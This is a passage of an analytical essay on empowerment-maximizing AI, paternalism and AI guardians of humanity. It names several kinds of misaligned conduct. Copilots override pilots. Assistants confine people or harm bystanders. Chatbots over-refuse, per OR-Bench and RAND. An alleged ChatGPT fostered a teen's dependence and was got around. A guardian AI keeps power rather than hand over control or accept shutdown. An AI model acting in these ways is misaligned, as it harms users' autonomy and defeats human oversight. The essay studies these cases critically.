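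Learning that the danger follows release could also wrongly push an assistant toward confinement. Suppose it finds that a confined man would have a 2.1% chance of dying soon after release and would otherwise have 10 bits for his remaining forty years, while keeping him safely at home would give him 6 bits for those years. A plain sum favors release, by 392 bit-years to 240. Heitzig and Potham's formula, with all three settings at 1 and no discounting, gives a total penalty of 0.88 for release and 0.63 for confinement, so their robot would keep him confined for life.

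In the earlier calculation, the strongest case for confinement was dementia, where keeping a woman indoors cut her death rate from 20% a year to 5%. Without discounting, and with 6 bits indoors instead of 10, confinement is worthwhile only if it brings the rate below 12%, which means preventing more than two in five deaths. A locked door could not plausibly do that, because people with advanced dementia die mostly of infections, heart disease and the dementia itself, and the door prevents only accidents outside. If it reduced her death rate from 20% to 19%, she would have about 32 bit-years confined, compared with 50 if she were free.

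### Laws moving in opposite directions

Several American states are making involuntary commitment easier. Emanuel and colleagues list New York, California, Oregon, Maryland, New Mexico and Washington, D.C., among the places where officials had expanded commitment or were considering doing so. In 2025, New York's legislators made clear that doctors may commit people whose mental illness leaves them unable to meet basic needs such as food, shelter or medical care. California has widened its definition of "gravely disabled" to include people with severe addiction alone. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to seek to overturn court precedents that impede the commitment of people who live on the streets and cannot care for themselves.

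England and Wales, by contrast, have moved to narrow the grounds for detention. The Mental Health Act 2025 lets doctors detain someone only if serious harm may otherwise result, and it requires a reasonable prospect that treatment will benefit the patient. It will also stop hospitals from detaining people for longer-term treatment because of autism or a learning disability alone. Ministers expect to phase in the changes over about ten years.

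The American reforms mainly affect patients whom doctors would have released under the old rules. If the Allegheny result holds elsewhere, more of them will die unless hospitals also protect their jobs and housing and arrange care for after they leave. Supporters could answer that people sleeping on the street have no job or home to lose, so commitment would harm them less. That may be right, but only 3% of the Allegheny patients had used a shelter in the previous year, too few for the researchers to measure the effect on them.

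Researchers could test this by repeating the Allegheny method in places that commit fewer people, and among homeless patients in New York and California. They would need records of when each patient left hospital, and enough cases to separate suicides from overdoses. Because doctors already disagree about borderline patients, a hospital could also randomly assign these patients to admission or daily home visits. It could then compare deaths, earnings and the patients' own opinions of their treatment a year later.

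The first step in evaluating guardianship is to count how often people come to harm after leaving it. Peru in 2018 and Colombia in 2019 passed laws to replace guardianship of disabled adults with forms of support, and their courts and health services hold records from before and after. If deaths, fraud and homelessness didn't rise among people who left guardianship, its defenders elsewhere would have to explain what it protects people from.

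## What AI systems built so far do when people take risks

Nobody appears to have built an assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment over her whole life, so no experiment shows what one would do when a real person takes a serious risk. Researchers have tested assistants that look a few moves ahead, in games and simulations where nobody can get hurt. The closest any of these has come to stopping a person from taking a risk is a copilot for a simulated moon lander that, at one setting, kept its pilot from landing. Commercial chatbots talk to people in danger every day, but their makers train them on written principles and human ratings, not on empowerment.

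### The copilot that hovered

In the game Lunar Lander, a player steers a small spacecraft with a main engine and two side engines and has to set it down between two flags. Most people find it very hard. Du and colleagues gave players a copilot that shared the controls and replaced a command when it estimated that another would score clearly better. The copilot couldn't see the flags and had only the player's last 20 commands to go on. It learned from the reward

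R = R_landing + c × E

where c sets how much empowerment counts. Computing E in bits would have taken too long, so at each moment the program tried ten random sequences of commands and measured how widely the craft's final positions spread. A steady craft in open space does well on this measure because it can go in many directions.

The researchers first tried values of c from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots, and 0.001 worked best. Higher values made the copilot prioritize keeping the craft steady, and when c was too high, it overrode the pilot and hovered.

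Twenty people then each practiced for 25 games and played 50 with each of two copilots, one with the empowerment term at its best setting and one without it. Players landed 33% of the time with the term and 17% without it. With the term, they also agreed somewhat less that the copilot often overrode useful commands (4.5 against 5.35 on a seven-point scale), though that difference could be chance. A small weight on empowerment therefore helped people without obviously taking control from them. It helped most when pilots made random errors. A simulated pilot that gave the wrong command 30% of the time landed in 31% of games with the empowerment copilot and 8.5% with the other, while one that kept repeating its last command gained nothing.

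Cannell attributes the hovering to the game's short horizon, and Zhao attributes it to the objective. Their explanations predict different results in a longer game. Suppose the craft has 6 bits of empowerment in the air but will crash when its fuel runs out in one minute. After landing, the crew has 1 bit during ten minutes of checks, then 8 bits beside a well-equipped base or 2 bits on a bare ridge, where the pilot wants to land.

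| Choice | Bit-minutes over one minute | Bit-minutes over one day |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | 6 | 6 |
| Land at the base | 1 | 11,450 |
| Land on the ridge | 1 | 2,870 |

A copilot that looks one minute ahead would hover, while one that looks a day ahead would land, as Cannell predicts, but would take the pilot to the base, as Zhao would expect. Even with the longer horizon, the copilot would still override the pilot whenever the pilot wanted something that offered fewer options. Researchers could easily test this by adding fuel and a second stage to the game.

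A later design for shared controls goes back to guessing the user's goal. The copilot in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) keeps a probability for each possible goal. It helps very little while these are spread out, and more as one goal becomes likely. Its developers tested it on 12 people moving a cursor and report that it avoids overriding users too early. It would take the pilot to the ridge once her intention was clear, because its rule for when to help doesn't cover goals that are themselves dangerous.

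### A companion that protects a player

In 2016, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton built a companion character for a dungeon game (*Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*). The player, the companion and the enemies take turns, and each can move, shoot or wait. The companion looks two moves ahead and scores each possible move with a weighted sum of three kinds of empowerment. The player's empowerment has a weight of 0.5, the companion's own has 0.2, and the companion's influence on what the player perceives has 0.3. This last term keeps the companion close enough to help.

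When an enemy is about to shoot the player, the companion kills the enemy, even if it is no threat to the companion. If enemies threaten both of them and the player would only be wounded, the companion escapes first, then comes back to rescue her. If she is one hit from death, it sacrifices itself. Salge told CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, that the companion had three motivations: to stay alive, to help the player and to sustain her empowerment.

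These actions remove threats without restricting the player's options, as when Salge and Polani's robot steps into a laser beam. The researchers used only scenes they had set up themselves, with no human players, and they didn't test a player who walks into danger on purpose. A companion that looks two moves ahead would probably follow her into a deadly room, because it couldn't foresee what was inside. The researchers warned that a longer lookahead could make it overcautious.

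The researchers got around the short lookahead by linking health to ability. In many games a character with one health point left moves and shoots as well as one at full health, so a companion that looks two moves ahead doesn't detect that she is close to death. In their modified version, a player with three of her four health points succeeds with only 75% of her actions, so every wound lowers her empowerment at once. The companion then protects her from injury as well as death. It also has a reason to keep her out of a fight she would win with a minor injury, if the fight falls within its lookahead.

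The researchers also had to remove some actions from the companion's predictions of what the player would do. At first it kept out of her line of fire, because it assumed that she was as likely to shoot it as to take any other action. An assistant that made the same assumption about a climber at the edge of a cliff, with stepping off as one of her five possible moves, would predict a one in five chance that she would step off and would keep her away from the edge. In fact, people hardly ever choose a fatal move.

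### Shelters and locked doors

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates an agent's empowerment from the number of different skills it can carry out from where it stands, then trains it to move to places where that number is high. In Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, the agents learned early in training to protect themselves by making tools and by building houses at night, when enemies appear, although nobody had rewarded them for surviving.

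The researchers measured empowerment only over the agent's inventory. They left out health, hunger and thirst because an agent could otherwise have raised its score by learning to control its health precisely, including how to lower it. An assistant built on the same principle would assign no value to a person's option of harming herself, and would have even less reason to leave that option open. The shelters are also a mild form of confinement, because an agent behind walls gives up some movement for the night. Nobody objects when an agent walls itself in, but no experiment has yet had an agent build walls around a person.

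Heitzig and Potham's robot comes closer to helping a person, though nothing in its grid world can hurt the simulated human. A locked door blocks her, and she can't open it. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way, without knowing where she wanted to go.

Adding a pit behind the door would turn the experiment into a test of paternalism. Suppose she can reach 8 squares (3 bits) with the door locked and 16 squares (4 bits) with it open, and a fall counts as death. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the other settings at 1, their formula favors opening the door only if her chance of falling in is below about one in 1,400 at each step. With a plain sum of bits, the limit is about one in 300. Both limits are strict for someone who might wander for hundreds of steps. The experiment would show whether a trained robot behaves as the formula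 implies.

Heitzig and Potham haven't tested whether their robot would give people the means to harm themselves. In 2025 they wrote that it would provide dangerous means only to someone both sufficiently rational and unlikely to use them for self-harm. Their 2026 paper drops the rationality condition. They call for tests with real people in settings where safety matters, and for independent attempts to break the approach.

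The programming assistant built by Ellis and colleagues hands control back to the user only when the next step is no longer predictable. Under this rule, it has no reason to stop and ask before a step that is predictable but irreversible, such as running a command that deletes old files.

### What the companies tell their chatbots

OpenAI publishes its rules for ChatGPT's behavior in a document called the Model Spec. Anthropic published a constitution for its chatbot, Claude, in January 2026. Neither company asks its chatbot to maximize anyone's options. Anthropic does write that Claude should support people's empowerment, by which it means treating their projects as worth taking seriously.

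For someone like the climber, the two documents lead to similar behavior. Anthropic says that when a legal activity endangers only the person asking, Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally lean toward autonomy. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to point out briefly when a request seems to conflict with the user's wider goals, and then to respect her decision. Both companies also warn against unnecessary lectures. Either chatbot should therefore help the climber plan the route and tell her about the avalanches.

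Both companies ask more of their chatbots when a life is in immediate danger. Claude should always give basic safety information or refer the person to emergency services, even if the business that runs the service has told it to stick to other subjects. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in late 2025, ChatGPT must not encourage or enable self-harm, and should respond with empathy and suggest help. The same section now covers signs of mania and delusion. ChatGPT should not try to intervene beyond the conversation.

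These rules resemble soft paternalism, since they leave ordinary risks to the user and call for more protection when a crisis may have impaired her judgment. But neither company describes a test of decision-making capacity. The chatbot has to guess from the text, which usually doesn't show whether the writer is drunk, fifteen years old or under pressure from someone in the room.

The rule against going beyond the conversation matters more as assistants gain control of calendars, payments and cars. An assistant that can cancel a reservation can warn the user, refuse to help or act against the user. Anthropic prefers Claude to raise concerns or decline to continue rather than take drastic steps on its own. By that standard, Claude could decline to book a hut for the climber, but should not secretly cancel a booking she had already made.

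### Too much caution and too little

Researchers measure excessive caution by asking chatbots questions that sound dangerous but are harmless. *OR-Bench*, a 2025 benchmark by Justin Cui and colleagues, contains 80,000 such questions on ten topics, including self-harm. Models that refused more of the truly harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. The correlation between the models' rankings on the two measures was 0.89, where 1 would mean the rankings matched exactly. For most of these models, safety training had made them more reluctant in general but not much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

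Ryan McBain and colleagues (2025), mostly at the research organization RAND, found a similar weakness in a narrower test. Clinicians rated how risky it would be to answer each of 30 questions about suicide directly, and the researchers then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. None of the chatbots directly answered the highest-risk questions, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the lowest-risk ones. Between these extremes, the level of risk made no clear difference to whether a chatbot answered, and Gemini was much less likely to answer than the others. A worried parent who wants to understand suicide statistics may therefore get no answer, while someone else gets one that clinicians would have withheld.

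OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million users, that is more than a million people a week. On a set of difficult conversations about self-harm, the company rated 91% of its updated model's answers as meeting its standards, compared with 77% for the previous version. Because OpenAI rated its own model and chose the cases for their difficulty, these figures are weak evidence of how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

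*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether chatbots help people keep control of their lives. In its tests of learning, a simulated student asks for help with a question but doesn't want to be told the answer, and the chatbot scores well if it explains what she needs to know without giving the answer. The researchers connect this with empowerment, because someone who learns can shape more of her future. Other tests check whether the chatbot leaves important decisions to the user. Overall, the chatbots showed low to moderate support for agency. Anthropic's models did best on average but worst at avoiding attempts to influence users' values.

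None of these tests distinguishes people who understand the risk they are taking from people who are impaired or misinformed. Researchers could write pairs of requests about the same dangerous climb, one from a woman who knows the route's death rate and one from a woman who has been drinking or misread the forecast. A soft paternalist would want the chatbot to help the first woman and slow down the second, so the score would be the difference between the two answers. A chatbot that refused both women, or helped both, would score zero, however cautious or respectful it seemed on other tests.

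### The lawsuits

Families have sued chatbot companies for doing too little to protect people. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had spent months talking to one of the company's chatbot characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her case to proceed. Character.AI and Google, which had close ties to the company, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others.

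Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his dependence on it and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but no one stepped in. In an amended complaint, they allege that OpenAI had replaced a rule telling ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm with an instruction to stay in them. OpenAI denies causing his death. It says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he got around its safeguards.

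Both sides of the autonomy debate could accept that a chatbot should protect a 16-year-old in crisis, since even Mill's principle covers only adults. The seven suits filed against OpenAI in California in November 2025 raise harder cases, because three of the four people who died were adults. If the allegations are true, those users weren't calmly carrying out settled decisions, and a soft paternalist would fault a chatbot that went along with them. A soft paternalist would want the chatbot to keep talking, question the person's reasons and involve other people, which takes much more skill than refusing.

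Lawsuits also push companies only toward caution. A family can sue over a death, but someone a chatbot needlessly sends to a crisis line has no comparable claim. Companies that fear large damages may treat every mention of death as an emergency, and terminally ill people and grieving relatives would then lose a place to talk.

OpenAI's response so far distinguishes people by age. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls and said it would try to contact the parents of a suicidal user under 18, or the authorities if harm was imminent. For adults, it had written in August that it might report threats against others to the police but was not reporting self-harm, out of respect for privacy. The adult policy is close to Mill's distinction between harm to others and harm to oneself.

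### Robots and sensors in care

Older people were among the first to use machines that had to decide whether to respect a risky choice. Around 2010, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson programmed a small robot to remind patients to take their medicine. If a patient refused, the robot weighed her autonomy against the harm she might suffer or the benefit she might lose, both of which grew as the hours passed. It accepted a refusal at first, reminded her again later, and notified a human overseer when the danger became serious enough. It never forced anyone to take medicine, but it would still have reported a capable patient who had decided to stop a treatment.

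In *Granny and the robots* (2012), Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey considered what might happen if care robots could foresee accidents. Switching off a forgotten stove seems helpful, but a robot that stops its owner from climbing on a chair or leaving the house could amount to a jailer. The Sharkeys called this prospect authoritarian robotics.

Heather Draper and Tom Sorell held 21 focus groups in Britain, France and the Netherlands with 123 older people, relatives and professional carers, and asked them about conflicts over how a home robot should behave. Participants mostly wanted persuasion and compromise, and they liked the idea of agreeing on the robot's role before it arrived. They tended to put autonomy ahead of other values, though sometimes not ahead of safety. Their preference for an agreement in advance fits the example of the climber who sets her own avalanche limit in the autumn.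 But the groups discussed imaginary robots, and people may feel differently after living with one.

Simpler monitoring devices have reached far more homes. The ATTILA trial, which Rebecca Gathercole and colleagues reported in 2021, randomly assigned 495 people with dementia in England to a full package of sensors and alarms or to a basic one. Over two years, the full package didn't significantly lengthen the time people stayed out of residential care. People with the full package rated their own quality of life lower than those with the basic one did, but their carers' ratings of their quality of life showed no such difference.

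Sensors could replace locks inside care homes, but staff at two Dutch facilities went on locking doors. Alistair Niemeijer and colleagues (2014) observed staff at one facility for people with dementia and one for people with intellectual disabilities, where tracking devices were meant to give residents more room to move. Staff grew tired of false alarms, continued their usual rounds and kept residents close by.

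A care home's system may also serve someone other than the resident. Yang and colleagues trained assistants to raise one simulated user's empowerment in grid worlds that also contained a bystander. The assistants reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on what the assistant could do and how the researchers defined its objective. More capable assistants did not always do more damage. If a daughter buys the sensors and receives the alerts, her mother is in the bystander's position. An assistant that maximized the daughter's empowerment could keep her mother indoors to give the daughter free evenings, without any concern for the mother's safety.

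## AI guardians for humanity as a whole

Human extinction would reduce everyone's empowerment to zero, as death does for one person, and leave nobody to restore it. A few researchers have therefore considered an AI system that would protect humanity as a whole. It would have to watch billions of people, most of whom threaten nobody, and sometimes stop them from acting.

Unlike the climber, who mainly risks her own life, a man who releases a lethal virus risks everyone else's, so even Mill would let others stop him, and stopping him isn't paternalism. A guardian would act paternalistically if it restricted people for their own good, for example by banning a technology that most of them wanted despite its risks. On Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, a reader objected to treating humanity as one person who might choose to die. The reader argued that a world government that ended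 humanity would be committing mass murder, not suicide, because different people want different things.

### Goertzel's AI nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed the guardian that later writers most often discuss. He worried that new technologies were letting smaller and smaller groups do more damage, and that governments react too slowly. He thought nobody could halt the technology, because if the United States stopped, China and Russia would see an opportunity. A vastly superhuman AI with reliably good goals might solve the problem, but nobody knows how to build one. He therefore suggested a more modest system to keep the world safe while researchers work out how to build the superhuman one.

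The nanny would be more intelligent than people, perhaps by as much as people are more intelligent than apes. It would have access to surveillance systems everywhere, online and in the physical world, and would control a large force of robots. It would also have connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems in homes. Goertzel would build these rules into it:

- It must not change its goals or rapidly change its own intelligence.
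- It must help to end disease, involuntary death and shortages of goods such as food, water and housing.
- It must prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals.
- It must avoid actions whose results a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance.
- It must stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it has misinterpreted its goals.
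- It must hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

An AI nanny could in principle prevent catastrophes and leave everything else to human governments, but Goertzel's list of goals for one also includes abolishing involuntary death. That goal would give the nanny a reason to keep climbers off a mountain where they might die in an avalanche, though not to stop someone who wants to die. His rule against actions that a strong majority would oppose might not protect climbers' freedom, since most people don't climb and might not oppose a ban.

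Goertzel himself disliked the idea of an AI nanny. He compared it to government, which he also finds offensive but thinks necessary, and he asked for more analysis and better alternatives before anyone built one. His 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a nanny that never gives up control and permanently prevents the Singularity, the point at which machines far more intelligent than people would rapidly transform the world.

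### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a more general argument for strong protection. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial), and some gray (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. As his main example, he imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Physicists could not have kept the secret for long, and a few angry people could then have destroyed many cities.

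Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition." In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, there is no reliable way to solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if it badly harmed them too. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

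Persuading would-be destroyers to change their minds would not help much, because a single remaining one might be enough to cause disaster. Bostrom estimates that halving their number would reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. Stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe. He concludes that protection against most black balls would require both extremely effective preventive policing and a world authority that can make states cooperate.

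Bostrom illustrates the policing with a device that everyone wears around the neck. Its cameras and microphones constantly send video and audio to computers, which alert a human officer to anything suspicious. He calculates that monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world output if it cost $140 per person a year. Unlike Goertzel's nanny, this system leaves the decision to a person. Bostrom's argument also covers only acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes. The climber could still go to the mountain, but she would have to wear the device.

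Even a very accurate system would flag mostly innocent people. Suppose one person in a million wants to destroy a city, or 8,000 people worldwide. If the system caught all of them and wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000, it would also flag 800,000 innocent people, or 100 for each real plotter. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter. A government that detained people on a 1% chance that they were plotters, far below the probability judges require for psychiatric commitment, would be treating one missed plotter as 99 times as bad as one mistaken detention.

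*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that continued technological development is assumed rather than certain. The first point reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because one such person is enough in Bostrom's worst cases. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance. This dispute is factual, and if no future technology would destroy civilization by default, the system would burden everyone without preventing any catastrophe of this kind.

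Bostrom gives no overall verdict on surveillance or global governance and acknowledges that both could help despots. He argues, however, that waiting for a clear threat may leave too little time to respond, because a surveillance system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery could spread within days. Governments could build the system early and leave it mostly unused, but he concedes that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism," a system of control that a later ruler would only have to switch on.

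### Extinction in the lifetime formula

The earlier formula for the value of a person's future, E/(d + h), can also describe humanity's future. Suppose the population stays the same size, with a newborn replacing each person who dies, and everyone has 10 bits of empowerment. The rate h is then the yearly risk of extinction. These calculations are illustrations, not published results.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six. At a constant annual rate, that is about 0.18% a year, and the risk over a thousand years would be 84%. Besides extinction, Ord's figure includes unrecoverable collapses and dystopias. The calculation counts these as zero bits of empowerment too, although people living through them would still have some choices.

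Suppose a guardian could permanently cut the risk to a tenth. The table shows how far people's empowerment could fall before an empowerment-maximizing AI would prefer no guardian.

| Discount rate | Lowest acceptable empowerment | Choices left out of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 2 |
| 0.1% | 4.2 bits | 18 |
| 0.5% | 7.6 bits | 190 |
| 1% | 8.6 bits | 390 |
| 5% | 9.7 bits | 820 |

With no discounting, the AI would consider the exchange fair even if everyone on earth lost all but two choices. At a discount rate of 1% a year, it would accept a loss of only about 1.4 bits. A designer might want a low rate here, because discounting now applies to other people's lives as well as to the later years of one person's life. But a rate of zero, which most philosophers consider fairest, would lead the AI to accept the greatest loss of choice.

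The answer also depends on whether the danger will pass without a guardian. Suppose the risk will fall to a tenth by itself after 200 years, perhaps because people learn to control their technology. An AI that does not discount the future would then accept a permanent guardian only if it left people at least 7.3 bits, or about 150 choices. But it would accept a guardian that took away all of their choices for 200 years and then restored them. The people alive during those centuries would lose about 1,700 bit-years for each place in the population, while those born later would gain about 14,800. The prospect of returning control later can therefore make an empowerment-maximizing AI more willing to restrict people in the meantime.

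Huemer (2020) makes a similar calculation in lives instead of bits. If humanity lasts another million years at about its present size, 100 trillion people will live in that time, so a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means an expected loss of 100 million lives. In Econlib (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan starts from the same risk but counts only the seven billion people then alive. He values removing it at $70 billion (7,000 lives at $10 million each) and adds that no sensible person loses sleep over such a risk. Whether a guardian looks worthwhile therefore depends far more on which people are counted than on how well it works.

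### Risks the guardian would add

Suppose the guardian, instead of working perfectly, might destroy humanity on the day it starts. If it doesn't, it will leave people with 8 bits of empowerment and cut the risk of extinction to a tenth of what it was. An empowerment-maximizing AI that doesn't discount the future would start this guardian unless the chance of disaster was above 87.5%. At a discount rate of 1%, the AI would refuse to start it even if doing so were perfectly safe. Few people would accept a seven in eight chance of immediate extinction for any later benefit, which is a strong reason to distrust the undiscounted sum.

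Ord also estimates that AI is the largest single source of danger, putting the risk from AI systems whose goals conflict with ours at one in ten over the century, more than half of the total. A guardian like Goertzel's would itself be an AI more intelligent than people, so its builders would have to solve much of the problem it was meant to postpone.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon object that building a safe nanny AI would require solving most or all of the problems of building an AI with reliably good goals, according to GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*. When Althaus (2011) shared the proposal on the forum LessWrong in *LINK*, Vladimir Nesov commented that the nanny seemed even harder to build, because its builders would also have to make it carry out one specific wish.

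Goertzel finds this implausible. He argues that the hardest problem is keeping an AI's goals stable while it redesigns itself to become far more intelligent, and his nanny would not redesign itself in this way. That is a fair reply about stability, but it doesn't show that builders could state the right goals, a problem that Goertzel admits has no perfect solution. The rule that the nanny should listen to people who think it has misinterpreted its goals helps only if the nanny interprets that rule correctly.

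The builders might also secretly program the nanny to obey them. Goertzel answers that they would have good reason not to, because rivals who suspected a secret password might capture and torture them for it. He also suggests making the project open, international and democratic. Bostrom proposes a technical safeguard for surveillance that would require several independent parties to approve each use and would show officials only the information they needed. This would make abuse harder, but it would not help if the parties colluded.

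### Lock-in

Jack Williamson described another danger in his story "With Folded Hands" (1947). Robots ordered to serve, obey and protect people take over every activity in which someone might get hurt. According to Tangent Online's *Dimension X — "With Folded Hands" by Jack Williamson*, they lobotomize people who resist. An empowerment-maximizing guardian would have a reason not to lobotomize people, because it would leave them with few options. But it might still ban dangerous or novel activities, as the robots do, if that made extinction less likely.

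In Econlib (2005), Caplan points out that the worst regimes of the twentieth century ended or softened fairly quickly, because Hitler lost a war and the successors of Stalin and Mao were less brutal. To last, a totalitarian state must find loyal successors, but as long as freer countries exist, it must let those successors see the outside world or fall behind. Caplan therefore fears any technology that solves succession and any movement toward world government. An AI guardian could solve succession because it would not grow old, and it could act as a world government because no country would be outside its reach.

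In his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He warned that exaggerated fears of disaster could become the excuse for creating such a government. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the risk much lower, because such a regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate competitors, resistance and political change. But a guardian with the powers Goertzel describes would already have overcome most of these obstacles. Neither estimate is therefore much use for judging how likely lasting tyranny would be once such a guardian existed.

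Maximizing empowerment doesn't reliably prevent permanent tyranny. Suppose a permanent tyranny left everyone 2 bits of empowerment, or four choices, and cut the risk of extinction to a tenth of its present level. Without discounting, it would score twice as high as a free world that kept the present risk. Ord counts an enforced dystopia with no way out as an existential catastrophe, like extinction. A designer who agreed would have to rule out such a world explicitly.

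Defenders of a guardian reply that refusing one is dangerous too. The writer Scott Alexander argued that without a central authority, competition forces everyone to sacrifice good things for power, because those who refuse lose. He accepted that central control risks another Stalin, but still wanted a "Gardener" to protect human values everywhere. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who discusses this argument and shares many of these fears, warns that the would-be gardeners resemble the AI systems they fear, since both want enough power to impose their own goals on the world.

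### Whether a handover clause can bind the guardian

Goertzel's main protection against lock-in is the handover after 200 years, which would give control to a more intelligent AI, not to people. He hopes that researchers will know by then how to make such a successor safe. If they don't, he suggests launching the nanny again for another couple of centuries, so its rule could go on indefinitely, as guardianships of individual adults can.

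An empowerment-maximizing guardian would have a reason to break the promise to give up control. Suppose it predicts that the risk of extinction will return to 0.18% a year if it steps down. Without discounting, it would score higher by staying in control as long as it left people more than 1 bit of empowerment. It would hand over willingly only if it expected its successor to be nearly as safe or to leave people much freer, and the guardian itself would make that assessment.

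A designer could make the handover a fixed rule that the nanny must follow regardless of its calculations. But Goertzel's other rules might conflict with it. The nanny has to prevent technologies that threaten its ability to carry out its goals, and a more intelligent AI is one of them. Researchers would need the nanny's permission to develop the successor, and it could delay the handover by judging each candidate too dangerous.

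Goertzel argues that an AI nanny would not become greedy for power, because "power corrupts" is a claim about human psychology, not about all intelligent systems. He may be right, but an empowerment-maximizing guardian would keep its power even without greed if it judged that people would be in greater danger without its protection.

The nanny's inability to change its goals would make the promise more reliable, but it would also make mistakes permanent. Goertzel considers what would happen if someone found a fatal flaw soon after launch, when nobody could undo the plan, and answers only "Oops." A switch for shutting the nanny down would solve this, but whoever controlled the switch could also use it to start the disasters that the nanny was built to prevent. Requiring many countries to agree before using it would reduce this danger but make a quick correction harder.

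Researchers could test handover clauses in small simulations. They could train a robot to control the exits of a grid world for a fixed number of steps, vary how dangerous the world becomes afterwards, and record whether the robot gives up control on time. If it did so only when the world was safe, that would confirm the worry.

### Recent proposals and calls to slow down

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025), suggests a much narrower guardian, an AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. One of its jobs would be to estimate the chance that an action proposed by another AI system would cause harm, and block the action if the chance was too high. Because it would check AI systems rather than people, it would not need cameras in anyone's home. But it would not protect against a person who built a weapon without AI, or against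 AI developers who refused to use the guardian.

Heitzig and Potham's objective comes closest to a guardian's, since it combines the power of a whole population and they expect a robot pursuing it to protect people and itself from harm. They don't propose putting such a robot in charge of the world. If someone did, it would restrict people more readily than a robot maximizing a plain sum of bits. With the formula's three settings at 1, a 1% discount rate and extinction counted as 0 bits for everyone from then on, the robot would accept a fall in people's power from 10 bits to 2.8, or about seven choices, to cut Ord's risk by 90%.

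As with a single user, the designer has to keep including the dead in the score, or extinction would get the best possible result. Each birth would also make the score worse, even if only slightly, so the robot would have a reason to discourage people from having children. This follows from one of the formula's axioms, under which adding a person with unlimited power changes nothing, which implies that adding anyone with less power makes the score worse. The formula was designed for a fixed group, and a guardian of humanity would need a different rule for people who don't yet exist.

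Calls to slow AI development differ from proposals for an AI guardian because they leave people in charge. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, asks for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of a "pivotal act," which Carlsmith discusses, falls between a ban and an AI guardian. Someone would use a powerful AI once to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, but the AI would not have to govern afterwards.

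A ban would still need some of the global governance that Bostrom describes, because Goertzel is right that a country that stopped alone might only help its rivals. Governments would have to inspect chip factories and large data centers, which are far fewer and easier to find than individual plotters. A ban might fail, and it would do nothing about engineered viruses. But governments could repeal the ban if it turned out to be a mistake.
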